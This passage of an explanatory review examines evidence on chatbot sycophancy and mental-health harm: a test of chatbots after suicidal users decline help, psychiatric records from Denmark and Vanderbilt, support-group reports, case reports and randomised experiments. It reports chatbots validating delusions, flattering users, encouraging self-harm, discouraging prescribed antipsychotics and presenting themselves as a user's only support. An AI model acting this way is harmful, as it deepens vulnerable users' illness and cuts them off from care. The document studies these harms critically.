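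Weilnhammer's slides, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, add that reducing one kind of risk can increase another. As a hypothetical example, a chatbot might seem dismissive to a depressed user if it avoids becoming their main source of support, but might encourage them to depend on it if it takes care never to seem dismissive.

### When a suicidal user declines outside help

Most tests of how chatbots handle suicidal users check whether the chatbot suggests a crisis line or a professional. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user refuses that suggestion. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user expressed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act that day. The user declined each recommendation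 of outside help, up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history.

All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. They differed widely in how long they persisted when the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. When the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, one reply began, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The chatbot asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else who could help.

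The table shows how six of the chatbots responded. The first three columns give percentages of replies to the user's refusals, and the last gives the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot recommended help again after the change of subject.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what made it hard to seek help | Recommended help again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
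| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.0% | 90.7% | 3.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

A chatbot that stops recommending help after one refusal is deferring to the user, but whether this is excessive depends on what it does instead. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about the user's safety, while Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its recommendation. A careful human helper would probably ask why the person did not want to talk to anyone, which both chatbots rarely did. Ursula Whiteside criticised ChatGPT for the same omission in its conversations with Sophie Rottenberg. When all 17 chatbots are counted together, they asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of the replies where they urged the user to seek help.

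Chatbots that gave up sooner were also much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This could keep someone talking while they are in danger, or it could reinforce their belief that nobody else would understand. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, because nobody has tested which response makes people more likely to seek help.

The newer version was less persistent than the older one in all five pairs compared. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's models, by about half. This study and DelusionEval measured different things, so the decline does not necessarily contradict the improvement in DelusionEval. A model can become better at discouraging self-harm and also quicker to stop suggesting a crisis line when a user does not want to call one.

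The measure of persistence is also strict, because the script moved on as soon as a reply did not recommend help. A chatbot that paused once to ask about the user's safety got the same score as one that never recommended help again. Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero, yet it recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. On that second measure, two of the five newer versions did better than their predecessors, two did slightly worse, and one, GPT-6 Luna, did much worse. The scripted user also refused in the same words every time and never explained or wavered, whereas a real person might.

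### How common such conversations are

All of these studies used conversations that had gone badly or that researchers had designed to be difficult, so they cannot show how often excessive validation occurs in ordinary use. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that gives some idea. Fewer than one in a thousand, or under 1,500 in all, had a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality.

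The rate looks low partly because most people use Claude for tasks such as work and study. The Stanford researchers cite an estimate by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that 2.9% of Claude conversations involve emotional support, advice or companionship. If all the severe cases were in that group, up to one in 29 of those conversations would be severe. The true figure is probably lower, since many of the delusions in the Stanford logs developed from conversations about physics, mathematics or fiction.

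A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are affected. The 19 people in the Stanford study averaged about 250 conversations each. If one conversation in a thousand were severe, and these were spread at random, 22% of people with 250 conversations would have at least one. Severe conversations probably cluster among a small number of people who keep returning to the same subject, so the share of users affected would be far lower, but each of them would have many such conversations.

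The Claude figure may not apply to other chatbots either. In DelusionEval, Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions five times as often as Claude Opus 4.7 when both replied to the same messages.

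## What clinical records and reports of harm show

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote but contain little reliable information about the user's health. Clinical records have better information on diagnoses, medication and the course of an illness, but the clinicians who write them have seldom read the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients mention using one but don't say what they tell it.

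### Danish psychiatric records

After warning in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions, Østergaard looked for signs of harm among patients in his own part of Denmark. His group searched psychiatric records, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The records covered all 53,974 people who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025, and contained 10.7 million notes.

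The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently and judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms. They used broad criteria, which included cases where a chatbot fed a delusion or a manic mood, but also cases where a patient with an eating disorder used one to count calories or a suicidal patient asked one about methods.

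The researchers found possible harm in 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Mania, depression, anxiety and several other categories had fewer than five patients each. In the notes, they also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

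Some of the 38 cases may not have involved excessive validation, since a chatbot can count calories without agreeing with the user's beliefs. Because privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual patients, the published results don't show whether the chatbot encouraged the six patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, sympathised with them, urged them to get help or just answered a question.

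### Why the Danish figures do not give a risk

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 53,974, or about one in 1,400, and 30% of the 126. Nobody systematically asked the patients whether they used a chatbot, so the number of users is unknown and neither percentage measures the risk of using one.

Including patients who never used a chatbot lowers the 0.07% figure, which also leaves out anyone whose harm went unnoticed. The 30% figure depends on what clinicians choose to write down. They will probably mention ChatGPT if a patient thinks it is sending secret messages, but not if the patient only asks it for recipes.

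Danish clinicians very likely recorded only a small fraction of their patients' chatbot use, judging by a German survey. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, whereas only 0.23% of the Danish patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot at all. Some of this gap reflects a real difference in use, since the Danish search began before ChatGPT's launch and the German survey ran from October 2025 to March 2026, but timing is very unlikely to explain all of a roughly 130-fold difference.

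How much this matters depends on whether they were more likely to record harmful use. Suppose they were *k* times as likely to mention a chatbot when it seemed to be doing harm. Since 38 of the 126 patients had notes suggesting harm and 88 did not, the share of all chatbot users with possible harm would be:

38 ÷ (38 + 88*k*)

| How much more often clinicians recorded harmful use | Share of users with possible harm |
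|---|---|
| Equally often (*k* = 1) | 30% |
| 10 times as often | 4% |
| 100 times as often | 0.4% |

Nobody has measured *k*, so the Danish records can't show whether the problem is rare or common. The percentages also assume that the researchers judged all 126 patients correctly from brief notes.

Østergaard told Aarhus University that "we are only seeing the tip of the iceberg". Notes mentioning possible harm became more frequent over time, though he thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff. He also argues that we now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That warning may be sensible, but it rests more on his account of how chatbots reinforce delusions than on these records. His group acknowledges that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

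Surveys of professionals are even harder to convert into a risk for patients. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 15% reported that patients had developed delusional thinking associated with AI use, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. This is a percentage of psychologists, each of whom sees many patients. If each psychologist saw 50 patients and only 15% of psychologists had an affected patient, one each, the rate among patients would be 0.3%.

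### Psychosis at an American medical centre

The Vanderbilt study by Bergson and colleagues first appeared in June 2026 and was in JAMA Psychiatry by October. Its search terms included general words such as "AI", but it covered only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. It found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 28 with delusions about AI but no documented use, and 17 who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

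The researchers sorted the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened into categories that Torous and two colleagues had proposed.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user through dialogue | 0 |
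| None of these | | 1 |

The 18 amplifier cases are the best evidence from clinical records that validation accompanies worsening psychosis. But the researchers worked from clinicians' notes, so in most cases they probably relied on what a patient or relative had told a doctor about the chatbot. This may also explain why they found no co-author cases, since without reading a conversation it is very hard to tell whether the chatbot introduced a delusional idea.

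Two raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83% of cases, and a third rater decided the rest. Bergson and colleagues point out that nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

Most of these patients had received psychiatric treatment before. Of the 28, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication, 24 had received outpatient treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Since 17 were in their first psychotic episode, at least five of those 17 must have been in a psychiatric hospital before. A first episode of psychosis is therefore weak evidence that someone was well before they started using a chatbot.

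First episodes were still much more common in this group (61%) than among patients with neutral use (18%) or with delusions about AI but no documented use (29%). People in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable, but doctors may also look harder for a trigger when the illness is new. If a patient with long-standing schizophrenia relapses, a doctor may attribute the relapse to the illness and never ask about ChatGPT.

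Bergson and colleagues calculate that 0.013% of Vanderbilt mental health patients had psychosis that worsened with chatbot use. This figure covers more than three years and includes only cases in which a clinician recorded a connection with AI. It measures something different from OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which counts signs in a single week, whatever their cause, although Bergson and colleagues say their result "converges" with it. The Vanderbilt figure also has the same problem as the Danish 0.07%, because nobody knows how many of the 215,712 Vanderbilt patients used a chatbot.

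The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This was to be expected because more than half of the search period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing fast. In the June version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers called AI psychosis an "infrequent but real phenomenon". In the journal version, they are more careful and state that the design "cannot establish causation".

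### 185 reports to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), a study from King's College London, analysed reports submitted through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners. The group also helped recruit for the Stanford chat-log study, so some of the same people may have taken part in both, and the two studies may not be independent.

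Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report. They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, which the researchers think might reflect sycophancy. Nearly half of the people with delusions believed that AI was conscious. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, three a suicide attempt, four self-harm and four a death by suicide.

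The raters often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 for both delusions and validation, and 0.35 for whether someone had developed a new mental illness. They gave different ratings for delusions in 29% of the accounts, and a third rater decided those cases. The accounts were short and written from memory, so the raters often could not tell how firmly a person had held a belief.

Users and their relatives also described rather different problems.

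| | Users' own accounts | Accounts by others |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Suspected new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives notice when someone withdraws from the family, and a person in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it as one, but users know what the chatbot wrote. Of the 95 accounts from users, 20 described a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with one of the 90 from others, possibly because relatives had not seen the conversations. More severe cases may also have reached the group through relatives, as Morrin and colleagues suggest.

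The questions probably account for some of the gap. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, then listed isolation again among the possible harms. It never asked about previous diagnoses, which makes it harder to tell whether the suspected new illnesses were new, since most came from accounts by others. The group did ask users about diagnoses, and 55% already had one. The overall figure of 32% is too low because it includes relatives, whom the group didn't ask.

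Everyone in the study had chosen to report harm to a group that exists to help people harmed by AI. Morrin and colleagues therefore describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection", not evidence of prevalence or causality. Reported onsets clustered in the middle of 2025, around the time of the GPT-4o problems, but the researchers accept that this may only reflect growing use.

### Whether validation was linked to delusions

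The Human Line Project figures appear to allow a test of the validation theory. Chatbots had validated beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports in which raters found delusions, and in 9 of the 83 in which raters did not clearly find them.

| | Reports | Beliefs validated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions clearly present | 102 | 50 | 49.0% |
| Delusions not clearly present | 83 | 9 | 10.8% |

49.0 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 4.5

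Validation was about 4.5 times as common in the reports with delusions as in those without. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it is very weak evidence that validation causes delusions, because of how the reports came to be written and rated.

The raters were looking for validated beliefs, and they could count only what people had written down. A relative who complains that a man thinks he has discovered a new law of physics will naturally include what ChatGPT told him about it. If someone complains of compulsive use or loneliness, there may be no unusual belief for a chatbot to validate, and the writer has no reason to mention whether it agreed with their ordinary opinions.

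Differences in what people mention could produce the whole result. Suppose chatbots had validated beliefs in exactly 60% of both groups. If writers mentioned it 82% of the time when delusions were the complaint but 18% of the time otherwise, the raters would find:

0.60 × 0.82 ≈ 49% and 0.60 × 0.18 ≈ 11%

Raters also judged delusions and validation from the same accounts. A rater who reads that a chatbot praised someone's theory may be more likely to call the theory a delusion. Agreement was as low as 0.52, so many accounts were borderline and this could have affected how they were rated. Some of the 83 reports also described possible delusions, so the two groups are less distinct than they appear in the table.

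Even perfect ratings would not show whether validation strengthened the delusions or only followed from them. A person with a delusion keeps bringing it up, which gives a sycophantic chatbot many chances to agree, so the two would occur together even if validation had no effect on the delusion. It would be more useful to compare people with similar early delusions whose chatbots either agreed or disagreed with them, but only three of the 185 reports described a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs.

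### Two episodes in the same patient

Case reports cover far fewer people but in far more detail. For *You’re Not Crazy*, doctors read the chat logs of the 26-year-old woman who had looked for an AI version of her dead brother. ChatGPT at first told her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. After she gave it more details about him and pressed it to use "magical realism energy", it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was "at the edge of something". She was in a psychiatric hospital a few hours later.

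She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. ChatGPT was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time her delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

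| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of sleep | Yes | Yes |
| Prescribed stimulant | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| Clear validation by the chatbot | Yes | Largely absent |
| Previous psychosis | No | Yes |

The second episode suggests that she could become psychotic without much validation, and her doctors accept that it supports a more coincidental role for chatbots. But someone who has just had one episode and stopped antipsychotic medication may relapse more easily, so the second episode doesn't show that she would have become psychotic the first time if ChatGPT had kept to its original answer. Her doctors concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had played "a facilitating or mediating role" in her first delusions.

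Her earlier depression and what she called a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking" may have contributed, in addition to her grief. Without the logs and a careful clinical interview, newspapers might have reported that a chatbot had driven a healthy professional mad.

### Mania after drug use

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the other detailed case, that of a man in his thirties in London with no psychiatric history. He took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. He also had gambling debts, stress at work and a parent who had died a few years earlier.

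In his transcript, ChatGPT gave him some good advice, telling him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also validated his beliefs and plans. It told him that he had a "billion-pound brain" and suggested branding for spreading his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care", though the question would not have reassured a doctor.

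Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the patient's illness and any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The patient's own view was that "psychosis made me vulnerable, and technology amplified that vulnerability".

The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment is stronger. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed in the emergency department, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. Doctors then detained him under mental health law because he couldn't judge his own need for care. His care plan banned ChatGPT. He accepted olanzapine on the ward and improved over two weeks.

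Even this link is weaker than it looks, because people with mania often see no need for medication, and he stopped taking olanzapine again during a later voluntary stay in a private hospital, after he had agreed to restrictions on his chatbot use. His improvement doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced him either, since the ban on ChatGPT came at the same time as medication, sleep and an end to the drugs.

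### What the case reports have in common

Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl with mania and psychosis whose parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had a family history of mood disorder and had previously had depressive symptoms with suicidal thoughts. Before she reached hospital, she had slept badly or not at all for a week, drunk highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder.

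Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, report on a 41-year-old man who thought "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his work with AI. He was sleeping very little and using cannabis and anabolic steroids, both of which had contributed to an earlier psychosis. The report doesn't describe the AI agreeing with any of his beliefs. Caldwell and Ho think the AI probably made him worse because he worked longer and longer hours with it and slept less.

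All four patients were badly short of sleep, which can bring on mania or psychosis by itself. The chatbot may have contributed to the girl's sleep loss, since she later said, "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it".

In the Harvard Gazette, Torous names long conversations and a belief that the chatbot is sentient as risk factors, because both are common in public reports of harm. The case reports and the Human Line Project data are consistent with this, but they don't show how common these features are among heavy users who stay well.

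A case report can sometimes establish a cause, if the harm has a distinctive mechanism that doctors can check. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists the case of a 60-year-old man who developed paranoia and hallucinations after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, based on information from a chatbot. Bromide poisoning is a known cause of such symptoms, so his doctors could explain the psychosis without guessing how the conversation had affected his beliefs. Validation leaves no comparable physical trace, so a delusion that a chatbot has strengthened looks the same to a psychiatrist as one that developed on its own.

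The list can also make a small body of evidence look large. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 clinical cases, but they label only four entries in their table simply as case reports. Most of the others are reviews, commentaries or other kinds of study, and some of these predate ChatGPT. The Danish study is counted as one case, and a review of news stories as another.

### What these reports are good for

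*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) points out that individual reports often reveal serious side effects before anyone has studied them systematically. These reports are meant to raise a signal, which is a reason to investigate. They can do that without a comparison group, and a few well-documented cases may be enough.

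The signal is fairly strong for delusions. Clinicians in Denmark, Tennessee, California and London have described patients whose delusions worsened during heavy chatbot use, and transcripts in two of the case reports confirm that the chatbot agreed with the patient. Reports also describe chatbots interfering with treatment in more than one case. Besides the man who refused olanzapine, Abesadze and colleagues list a 19-year-old whose chatbot supported his fears about antipsychotics. His illness seemed resistant to treatment, but he had not been taking his tablets as prescribed. He improved after he switched to injections, received education about his illness and got more support from other people.

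These cases give clinicians good reason to ask patients what they discuss with chatbots, as both Bergson and Diel and their colleagues recommend. Asking takes little effort and could reveal that a patient is about to stop taking a medicine. It would also start to provide a count of users, which the Danish and American studies lacked.

### How little the records reveal about suicide

The evidence is much weaker for suicide and self-harm. Bergson and colleagues recorded patients' past suicide attempts but did not study suicidal behaviour as an outcome. Five of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use had previously attempted suicide, compared with seven of the 17 who had used AI neutrally. The difference was not statistically significant.

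The share of reports that involve suicide depends heavily on who collects them. Chung and colleagues reviewed 71 news articles about 36 people, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with enough information on the outcome, 57% reported a death by suicide. The figure was 2% among the Human Line Project's reports. A death is more newsworthy than a delusion that led to someone losing a job, while a support group mostly hears from people who are still alive, so neither percentage indicates how often chatbot use ends in suicide.

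The news articles were also based on little medical evidence. Just over half relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one of the 61 cited medical or police documents. Journalists may therefore know much less than a psychiatrist about the illness of the person who died, even if they know more about what the chatbot wrote.

Surveys find many more people who say a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and 13.0% reported that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Both figures depend on how the adolescents interpreted the replies, and neither measures whether anyone acted on them.

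Diel and colleagues asked patients at a German clinic whether they had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and let each patient decide what counted as one. Of the 197 who answered, 121 had, and 82 of those (68%) found it unhelpful. This result is much less favourable than that of the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, which asked about AI conversations in general. The clinic sample would also have missed people whom a chatbot had helped so much that they never sought treatment.

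An unhelpful reply is not necessarily harmful, and the German patients' comments give mixed evidence of harm. One had talked to a chatbot while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to". Another complained that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before". Some patients with eating disorders used one for calorie counting or weight loss, and one of them, who had bulimia, was still doing so. A chatbot could support self-destructive behaviour in these patients simply by helping with these tasks.

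None of these studies recorded whether a chatbot agreed with suicidal people who said they were a burden or their situation was hopeless. Clinical notes are unlikely to include this unless the patient brought it up, and clinicians can't ask patients who have died.

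## Whether validation changes what people believe and do

By the time a psychiatrist writes a note about a patient's chatbot use, the illness and the conversations have often been developing together for weeks, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. In an experiment, researchers can assign chatbots at random. People who are lonely, short of sleep or becoming ill then end up in each group in roughly equal numbers, as do people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbots must have caused the difference. Random assignment also rules out reverse causation, because how someone feels can't affect which chatbot they get.

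However, a randomised experiment can only show differences between the groups it compares. If one group talks to a chatbot that approves of what they did and the other to one that disapproves, the result can't show how either compares with using no chatbot. Several of the main experiments seem to contradict one another largely because they used different comparisons.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

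Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than humans, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On 3,027 general advice questions, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points.

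The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

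These rates exclude replies that neither explicitly approved nor disapproved. For the harmful acts, a typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of all 6,560. Self-harm was one of 20 categories in that set, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how the models responded to statements about self-harm.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed them, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants in all three rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much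 higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed a quarrel of their own, but half a point is still a large change for one short conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had used the non-sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. Writing a letter for a study is closer to real behaviour than answering a survey question, though easier than apologising in person.

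Both ratings depended on whether the reply approved of the action. A warm tone made no detectable difference to either rating, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. This fits the distinction between emotional validation and action validation, and gives developers another reason to think they can reduce action validation without losing emotional validation.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair. Those who saw it as more objective were more influenced by its approval.

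The experiments had no neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore have arisen because approval made people more stubborn, because disapproval made them more willing to apologise, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a later paper by a group that includes Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who used the neutral one.

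The two studies measured slightly different things, but together they suggest that much of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the chatbot that told people they were wrong. This still matters for vulnerable users, because a careful helper would sometimes challenge them. If a chatbot never does so, they miss that benefit, even if they end up no worse off than before.

### Political opinions and private theories

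Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, used better comparisons. Vladimir Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026) describes the three experiments, which had 3,285 participants in all. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an ordinary version, one that validated their views or one that questioned them, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people and GPT-5.

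Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The validating chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average for traits such as intelligence and empathy. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that the effect on political attitudes came from chatbots explicitly instructed to agree, and that the ordinary versions had no such effect.

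The third experiment, with 1,183 people, compared chatbots that validated or challenged the user without offering facts with chatbots that supplied facts about the topic. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chatbots. This fits the Bayesian model by Chandra and colleagues, in which selected truths were enough to mislead. The result also suggests that telling users they're right may matter less than giving them reasons to think so. Approval might matter more to someone in despair than to someone discussing healthcare policy, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

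*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* did find that an ordinary chatbot increased confidence. In its experiment, 557 people tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third. The researchers could not distinguish this effect from that of a chatbot instructed to give examples that confirmed the user's guess. Random sequences that followed the true rule were more useful because they exposed wrong guesses.

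An ordinary chatbot may have failed to shift people's views on gun control because most people already know the arguments against their position. People guessing number rules don't already know the arguments against a rule they have just invented. Someone alone with a new theory of physics is in much the same position, so the number-rule result is probably the better guide to delusions.

### An agreeable chatbot that moderated people's choices

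In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann compared chatbot users with people who used no chatbot. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how share prices would move. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision.

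The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

This is probably because even a slanted reply contains some information the user hadn't considered. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people's views less close together, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than using no chatbot.

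This is the best evidence against the claim that sycophantic chatbots generally push people further in the direction they were already going. But it also confirms that more sycophancy does more harm than less, which is the relevant comparison if companies can choose how agreeable to make their chatbots. The decisions were also very different from those people make in a crisis. A chatbot talking to a suicidal person might likewise mention something the person had overlooked, such as how much their family would grieve, but a person in despair may not weigh it as calmly as someone considering an investment tip.

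Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas those in the studies by Cheng and Rathje preferred sycophancy. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, so people may like agreement only up to a point.

### How often people follow a chatbot's advice

For agreement to lead to self-harm, people would have to act on what a chatbot tells them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether they do, in 2,302 British adults, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a health, career or relationship problem, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

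Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that people readily report following a chatbot's suggestions of any kind. Nobody checked these reports, so some people may have exaggerated. More worryingly, people were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still said they had followed the advice.

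Following advice brought no special benefit. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, about 6 to 8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or became noticeably worse. All the groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether these people would have done better without one.

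The researchers assigned the topic and the style of advice, but only measured sycophancy afterwards, from the transcripts. They found no overall link between sycophancy and following advice. An exploratory analysis did link flattery with following advice, but people who invite flattery may also be more inclined to do what a chatbot suggests. The trial therefore shows that many people say they act on a chatbot's advice, but not that validation makes them do so.

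### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the longest experiment on sycophancy itself. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval might be unwise, including neglecting sleep and unhealthy ways of coping, so of these trials, this one came closest to studying self-destructive behaviour.

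After their conversations, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more determined to act on its advice than those who used the other two. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent about as much time with other people, and their general emotional well-being was no different. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

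An earlier experiment by the same team, with 592 people, may be more relevant to suicide. After one conversation about a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more likely than those who used a neutral one to feel they had talked about the problem enough. They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers did not check whether participants then avoided talking to those people. Still, this is the best experimental support for Laura Reiley's belief that her daughter might have told someone about her suicidal thoughts if she had not been telling ChatGPT.

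### Why the link between heavy use and loneliness is still observational

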